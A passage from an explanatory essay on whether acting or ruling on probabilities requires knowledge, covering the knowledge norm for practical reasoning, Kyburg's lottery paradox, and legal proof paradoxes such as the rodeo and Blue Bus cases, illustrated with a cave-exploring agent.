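In Hawthorne and Stanley's second example, the action is right but the reasoning is still bad. Someone sells a ticket for $5 because it will lose, when its expected return is $2. A Bayesian would sell too, but because $5 is more than $2. The two sides agree about what to do in both examples, and that "it will lose" is a poor reason for doing it.

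They seem to differ when an agent has to act without knowing the relevant fact. Suppose a driver at a fork thinks there is a 70% chance that a restaurant is to the left, and has no way to check. Hawthorne and Stanley accept that turning left may well be rational. On their account, the driver's reason should be that the restaurant is *more likely* to be on the left, which the driver can know, rather than that it is on the left, which the driver doesn't know. The driver could also rely on the facts behind the estimate, such as that three out of five people pointed that way.

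The distinction affects what people do. Someone who thinks rain is likely takes an umbrella on a walk, while someone who believes it *will* rain stays at home.

This version of the knowledge rule lets an agent act on shares as long as it knows them. An agent can know that [1,3] has a 31% chance of holding a pit if it knows the rules of the textbook game, but not if it has merely assumed a density. In that case, it may still know enough about the cave's symmetry to tell that [1,3] is safer than [2,2]. The knowledge rule therefore leads back to the problem of justifying the prior.

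The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objects that people often have to choose whatever seems likely enough to succeed without too great a loss. By "likely", Schwarz means the person's own degree of confidence, which doesn't require knowing any probability. Hawthorne and Stanley discuss a similar case, in which someone rushes out with an umbrella before having time to learn the chance of rain. They say this person breaks the rule but has a good excuse. Their answer doesn't help an agent in a flooding cave decide which square to enter, though it may be a fair way to assign blame.

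### Checking what one already knows

In *Subject-Sensitive Invariantism and the Knowledge Norm for Practical Reasoning*, Brown (2008) argues that knowledge is neither necessary nor sufficient for relying on a claim.

In one example, a woman checks a railway website, sees a 12.20 train listed and plans to catch it. Unknown to her, a hacker has replaced the timetable with last season's, which happens to list the same train. Many philosophers would say that she doesn't know there is a train at 12.20, since she is right only by luck. But she had no reason to doubt the website, and it seems fine that she relied on it.

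A person can also know something without having reason enough to act on it. Suppose a surgeon has examined a patient in the morning and knows that the left kidney is the diseased one. Before operating in the afternoon, she checks the records. A nurse explains to a puzzled student that the surgeon knows which kidney it is, but shouldn't operate before checking because of what would happen if she removed the wrong one. Similarly, someone who knows that she was born in England would be foolish to accept a bet that wins her £1 if she was and loses her home if she wasn't.

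Hawthorne and Stanley suggest that a person may lose knowledge when the stakes rise, so that the surgeon no longer knows which kidney to operate on when she is about to cut. Brown replies that this doesn't help with bets that have low stakes but very long odds. For example, it would still be irrational to bet on one's place of birth if winning paid a millionth of a millionth of a penny and losing cost £3. Brown concludes that the standard for relying on a claim varies with the situation.

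A risk threshold that depends on the stakes leads to the same conclusion about the surgeon. Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that she has misremembered the side, and that checking the records takes a minute and would reveal the mistake. She should check if removing the wrong kidney is worse than losing 10,000 minutes, or about a week. She can make this comparison without deciding whether a 99.99% chance counts as knowledge.

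### The lottery paradox

Henry Kyburg showed in 1961 that an agent can end up accepting claims that cannot all be true if it treats a claim as true whenever the claim holds in a large enough share of possible states. This rule is one way to combine the two approaches.

Suppose an agent accepts every claim that is true in more than 99% of possible states. A fair lottery has 1,000 tickets and exactly one winner. The claim "ticket 1 will lose" is true in 99.9% of possible states, so the agent accepts it, along with the same claim about each of the other 999 tickets. Together, these claims imply that no ticket will win. But the agent also accepts that one ticket will win, so its accepted claims contradict each other.

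With a higher threshold, the contradiction still appears in a large enough lottery. At 99.99%, that means more than 10,000 tickets. It also appears with a threshold of 75% in a cave where three of 15 squares hold pits. Before the agent observes anything, each square has an 80% chance of being clear, so the agent accepts that each of the 15 is clear while knowing that three are not. If it reasons classically from these beliefs, it can "prove" any square safe, as it could after contradictory sensor readings.

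The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief* distinguishes full belief, which an agent either has or lacks, from partial belief, which comes in degrees. The formal theories of full belief it introduces require beliefs to be consistent and to include everything that follows from them. An acceptance threshold below 100% cannot guarantee both. Kyburg gave up the requirement that an agent who accepts two claims must also accept their combination. Hawthorne and Stanley keep that requirement but deny that anyone knows from the odds alone that a lottery ticket will lose. The classical agent avoids the lottery paradox by accepting only claims with a share of 100%.

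A Bayesian agent can avoid the lottery paradox by not accepting any undetermined claim as true. It would pay up to 99.9 points for a bet that returns 100 points if ticket 1 loses, and the same for each other ticket. It would pay nothing for a bet that *every* ticket loses. These prices are consistent because they all come from the same 1,000 states, each with a different winning ticket.

The paradox is therefore an argument against turning high shares into accepted facts, but it does not show that an agent should ignore the shares when it acts. In the cave, the agent can enter [1,3] because that square has the lowest risk, without asserting that it is clear. It can continue to allow for the 31% chance of a pit there.

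Courts don't have this freedom, because they have to announce findings. In a civil trial, a claim usually has to be more likely true than false to count as proved. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a plaintiff who has to prove two independent claims, each of which the evidence makes 70% likely. Common law courts apparently treat the two together as proved if each is proved separately, even though the chance that both are true is only 49%.

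### A thousand spectators at a rodeo

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen imagined a rodeo with 1,000 people in the seats, of whom only 499 had paid. The organisers issued no tickets, and nobody can say who paid. The organisers pick one spectator at random and sue for the price of admission. The chance that this person didn't pay is 50.1%, so on the usual civil standard of "more likely than not", the organisers should win. Cohen thinks this would be plainly unjust, and most people who have written about the case agree.

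The same 50.1% applies to everyone in the seats. If it is enough for one verdict, the management could sue all 1,000 spectators and win every case, including those against the 499 who paid. Yet this would produce 499 wrong verdicts, fewer than the 501 that would result from dismissing every case. In general, a threshold of 50% minimises the expected number of wrong verdicts, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

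The verdict would seem wrong even if the margin were wide. In another standard example, 99 of 100 prisoners in a yard attack and kill a guard, and nothing shows which prisoner took no part. A prisoner picked at random is 99% likely to be guilty, but few people would convict on that basis.

Real courts have shown the same reluctance. Martin Smith's *When Does Evidence Suffice for Conviction?* describes a 1941 Massachusetts case in which a bus forced Betty Smith's car into a parked car and didn't stop. She sued Rapid Transit, the only company with a regular route on that street. Most buses there were its own, so it was probably responsible, but she lost. The appeal court said that the "mathematical chances" perhaps favoured her slightly, and that this was not enough.

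Courts accept some testimony that is no more reliable than the statistical evidence they reject. Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012), in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, compare two versions of a bus accident. In one, a witness who is right about 70% of the time says the bus belonged to the Blue Bus Company. In the other, there is no witness, but the company owns 70% of the local buses. The chance of error is 30% in both versions, yet a court would normally rule against the company only in the first. If the share of possible states were all that mattered, both versions should lead to the same verdict.

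### Sensitivity and incentives

Enoch and colleagues trace the difference to what they call *sensitivity*. A belief is sensitive if the person would probably not have held it if it were false. If the bus had belonged to another company, the witness would probably not have named Blue Bus, but Blue Bus would still have owned 70% of the buses. Likewise, if the spectator at the rodeo had paid, the count would have been almost the same, and the court would still have ruled against them.

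Sensitivity also explains how people judge lottery tickets. People say they know a ticket has lost if they have read the winning numbers in a newspaper, but not if they have only the odds, even when the chance of error is one in a million in both cases. The newspaper would probably have printed different numbers if the ticket had won.

But Enoch and colleagues deny that courts should care about knowledge for its own sake. They ask readers to choose between two criminal justice systems for their own children to live under. One convicts only when its courts know that the accused is guilty, and the other convicts fewer innocent people. They argue that preferring the first would be a kind of fetishism about knowledge.

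They instead defend the law's practice by its effect on behaviour. Suppose that 98% of the people at an event are gatecrashers, and that courts rule against spectators on that figure alone. John, who is deciding whether to pay, has almost no effect on the percentage, so he will be liable whether he pays or not. If admission and the court's award are both $10, he loses $20 by paying at the gate and $10 by not paying, so the rule removes his reason to pay. A rule that relies on witnesses or video gives him a reason to pay, because his own conduct affects the evidence.

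The incentive argument is compatible with the Bayesian rule because a verdict's effects on future spectators are part of the payoff and can outweigh a small gain in accuracy. In the cave, by contrast, how the agent decides has no effect on the pits. Enoch and colleagues themselves say that statistics can justify an action such as avoiding the sandwiches at a deli with a bad record.

The argument also has limits within the law. A company deciding how carefully its drivers should drive has different incentives from John's. When relying on statistics does no such harm, Enoch and colleagues see no practical reason for courts to discount them.

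### Errors that need explaining

Smith argues that sensitivity is the wrong test for whether a court can rely on evidence. Suppose a witness truthfully reports seeing a Blue Bus but would have named the company even if it had been another company's bus, because of a private grudge. The testimony isn't sensitive, yet a court that doesn't know about the grudge can reasonably rely on it.

Statistical evidence can also be sensitive without justifying a conviction. Suppose people carry 100 televisions out of a shop during looting, and the till shows that someone paid for only one of them. Joe was carrying one, so he is 99% likely to be a thief. Suppose also that he stole it on impulse when he saw the looting. If he hadn't stolen it, he would have left without a television, and the evidence against him would not exist. The evidence is therefore sensitive, but the court still shouldn't convict him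 on it. The court also can't check whether the evidence is sensitive without first deciding whether Joe is guilty.

Smith proposes that a verdict needs *normic support*. Evidence gives a claim normic support if the claim being false despite the evidence would need more explanation than the claim and the evidence both being true. If a witness falsely names Blue Bus, there must be an explanation, such as a lie, a hallucination or a misleading logo. No such explanation is needed if Joe turns out to be the one customer who paid, because one of the customers had to be the one who did.

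On this view, a claim can be highly probable and have no normic support at all. However long the odds against a lottery ticket, they give no normic support to the claim that it will lose. Most of the Bayesian agent's reasons in the cave are similar. If it enters [1,3] and dies, the pit there needs no special explanation, since it was always one of the possibilities.

Di Bello, in *Proof Paradoxes and Normic Support*, objects that the test may exclude too much. Smith holds that a DNA match found by searching a database lacks normic support when there is no other evidence. Di Bello argues that, if so, virtually no evidence used at trials has normic support. Enoch and colleagues object, more practically, that a wrong verdict harms the defendant just as much whether or not the error needs explaining.

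Smith's account fits best as a standard for accusing or blaming someone. He says that believing Joe is a thief because of the 99% would wrong him, even if the belief stayed private, but that one may believe he is *very likely* a thief. This is again the distinction between accepting a claim and holding a share, now with a moral reason behind it. That reason doesn't apply to an agent that avoids [2,2] because the square probably holds a pit, since doing so wrongs nobody.

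### How legal probabilists reply

*Legal probabilists*, who analyse trials with probability theory, have several answers. Some reject the intuition, pointing out that eyewitnesses are often unreliable and that preferring them to equally accurate statistics may be a bias. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that few people have defended this view.

Others accept the intuition but deny that the probability is above the threshold. If a plaintiff offers only a market share, a court might suspect that better evidence exists and lower its estimate. This could explain the bus case but not the rodeo case, where by stipulation there is no other evidence.

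A third group keeps the threshold but adds a condition on how the court arrives at the probability. The philosopher Sarah Moss argues that a belief about a probability can be knowledge. On this account, a civil court must *know* that the defendant is at least 50% likely to be liable, and a bare statistic may not provide that knowledge. Lee-Stronach (2023), in *Just probabilities*, also defends thresholds, but argues that deriving the right probability requires both statistics and a causal analysis of how the evidence came about.

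The rodeo example may also be a poor guide to trials. *Statistical Evidence and the Problem of Specification* (2021) notes that legal cases don't normally start with a defendant and then look for something they might have done.

Ross argues in *Justice in Epistemic Gaps* that dismissing a case for lack of individual evidence can also be a serious injustice to the person who was harmed, and that courts should sometimes impose liability on statistics alone. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories*, a 1980 California case, several companies had sold the same drug, which had caused cancer, and no one could establish whose product had harmed the victim. The court used the companies' market shares to assign liability. If it had insisted on proof against a particular company, the victim would have received nothing, even if it was certain that one of them was responsible.
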